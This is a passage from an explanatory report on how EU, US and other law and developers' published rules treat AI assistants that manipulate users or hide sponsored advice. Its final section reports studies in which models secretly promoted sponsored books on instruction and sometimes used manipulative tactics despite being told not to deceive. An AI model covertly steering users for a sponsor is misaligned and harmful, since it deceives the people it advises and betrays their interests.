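The requirement of significant harm excludes the running shoes example. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome rather than by the harm to a person's reasoning. They also worry that small harms to individuals may add up across a society. The Commission considers scale when it assesses harm, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on each individual must also be significant. An assistant that got a million people to overpay by €5 each would probably not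 break this rule.

Two other provisions may protect people better in such cases. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, again if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes, which resembles the situation of Nadia's brother. Under the EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business that hides the commercial purpose of its advice commits a misleading omission if this is likely to change what an average consumer buys. That rule doesn't require significant harm, so it fits the case of the shoes much better than the AI Act does.

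National authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking Article 5, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design interactive systems so that people learn they are talking to a machine no later than the first interaction, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit that exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" does not meet the requirement. In riskier settings, such as financial advice or companion apps, the Commission expects reminders during the conversation.

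Under these rules, if Nadia reads a draft and sends it to her brother herself, nobody has to tell him about the assistant, because it isn't interacting with him. If the assistant agrees on its own to a call on Thursday, its provider must have designed it to tell him that it is an AI and acts for Nadia. The Commission also says this duty doesn't cover autocomplete, although hidden bias in autocomplete shifted people's opinions in experiments.

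A separate duty requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect such content. The duty doesn't cover grammar correction, but according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), it does cover paraphrasing that changes meaning, style or structure. Nadia's brother could then in principle check whether her refusal came from an AI, but only if he suspected it and the mark survived copying.

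This part of the Act doesn't require an assistant to disclose who pays for its advice. Disclosing that an assistant is an AI doesn't make its manipulation lawful.

In July 2026, the EU postponed parts of the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, set out the new dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
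|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for older generative systems | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026, after a grace period |
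| Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

From 2 December 2026, the rules most relevant to assistants will all apply. The European Commission's guidance on disclosure has a weaker status. The Commission approved the text in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but said that the guidelines would apply only once it had formally adopted them in every EU language.

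### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those involving chatbots. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Its published policy since 2015 has been that an advertisement may be deceptive if people would mistake it for independent content. An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as neutral advice fits that description well.

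A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Experiments on whether people notice manipulation could become legal evidence about whether they could have avoided the injury. If most shoppers report no bias in a chatbot that is promoting a sponsor's products, a company can hardly argue that those shoppers could reasonably have avoided being harmed.

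Several states have added laws about chatbots.

| State and subject | In effect since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California, bots | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its being a bot in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | May 2025 | A chatbot that advertises a product in conversation must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsor |
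| Maine, chatbots in trade | September 2025 | Businesses must tell consumers about a chatbot that could pass for a person |
| New York, companions | November 2025 | The companion must tell users that it isn't human, at the start and every three hours, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California, companions | January 2026 | Operators must disclose the AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and have a procedure for suicidal users |

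Most of these laws address people mistaking a machine for a person, which is not Nadia's problem. Utah's is the only law in the table that directly addresses sponsored advice, and it covers only mental-health chatbots.

People who say a chatbot harmed them have also turned to older law. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) describes plaintiffs suing developers for negligence and product liability, alleging that chatbots worsened mental health crises and didn't act on warning signs. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the company behind Character.AI. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

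### Whom do an assistant's words bind?

A company generally has to answer for it when its chatbot misinforms a customer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a family funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

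In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted the airline's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it made the airline compensate him for bad information rather than enforce a promise.

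A chatbot can also commit a company to a contract. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), from the law firm McDermott, compares the chatbot to a vending machine and argues that enforceability depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, reaches a similar conclusion through apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound by someone it has allowed to appear to act for it. The article adds that companies would have less reason to supervise their chatbots if they could disclaim the chatbots' promises.

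Reasonableness also protects companies. In 2023, a man got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a large Chevrolet for $1 and call the deal legally binding. He could hardly have believed that the dealer had authorised it, and the dealer didn't honour it.

Users can be bound by their own agents too. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The Act's drafters foresaw autonomous programs and suggested that courts could interpret the term to include them. If Nadia authorises an assistant to find and accept a loan, she will probably have to repay it. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, but it wasn't written for mistakes made by their own software.

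Courts may also struggle to decide what an agent "knew". In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered a program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a trading platform. The judges looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, and held that the platform couldn't cancel the trades. This approach works for fixed rules that somebody wrote, but it is harder to apply to an AI assistant, because nobody at the company writes a rule about Nadia's loan.

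Most of these cases don't cover her original problem, because the assistant belonged to neither her nor the lender. The lender hadn't presented the assistant as its representative, and the assistant's developer wasn't selling loans. She or her brother might sue the developer for careless or disloyal advice, but the court would have to return to the unsettled question of whether the developer owed them a duty of care or loyalty.

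### What developers promise

Developers have also written rules for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis, and must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains something like each of the three ethical tests. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It should encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users' basic interests.

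Outsiders can read these rules and test how a model behaves, but they can't examine a human adviser's conscience. In one such test, the e-book experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all followed the instruction to secretly promote sponsored books. This may not have clearly broken the rules, because the instructions said that participants had consented to deception. But a dishonest shop could make the same claim, and a model couldn't check it.

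Besides publishing rules, Google DeepMind has disclosed how it tests for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues explain how they produced the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro documentation, and they have released their test materials so that others can repeat the work. In their study, the model sometimes used manipulative tactics even when it was instructed not to deceive anyone, so a written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

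Outsiders generally can't see the hidden instructions a business gives its assistant, or the ratings a developer used to train it. Regulators may see more. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation and to report to the Commission's AI Office, but the public doesn't get the full reports.

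Published promises can still have legal force. If a company tells customers that its assistant has no hidden agenda and then sells advertisers placement in the assistant's advice, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. Someone would first have to find out about the sales, most likely an employee, an investigator or an advertiser with a contract.
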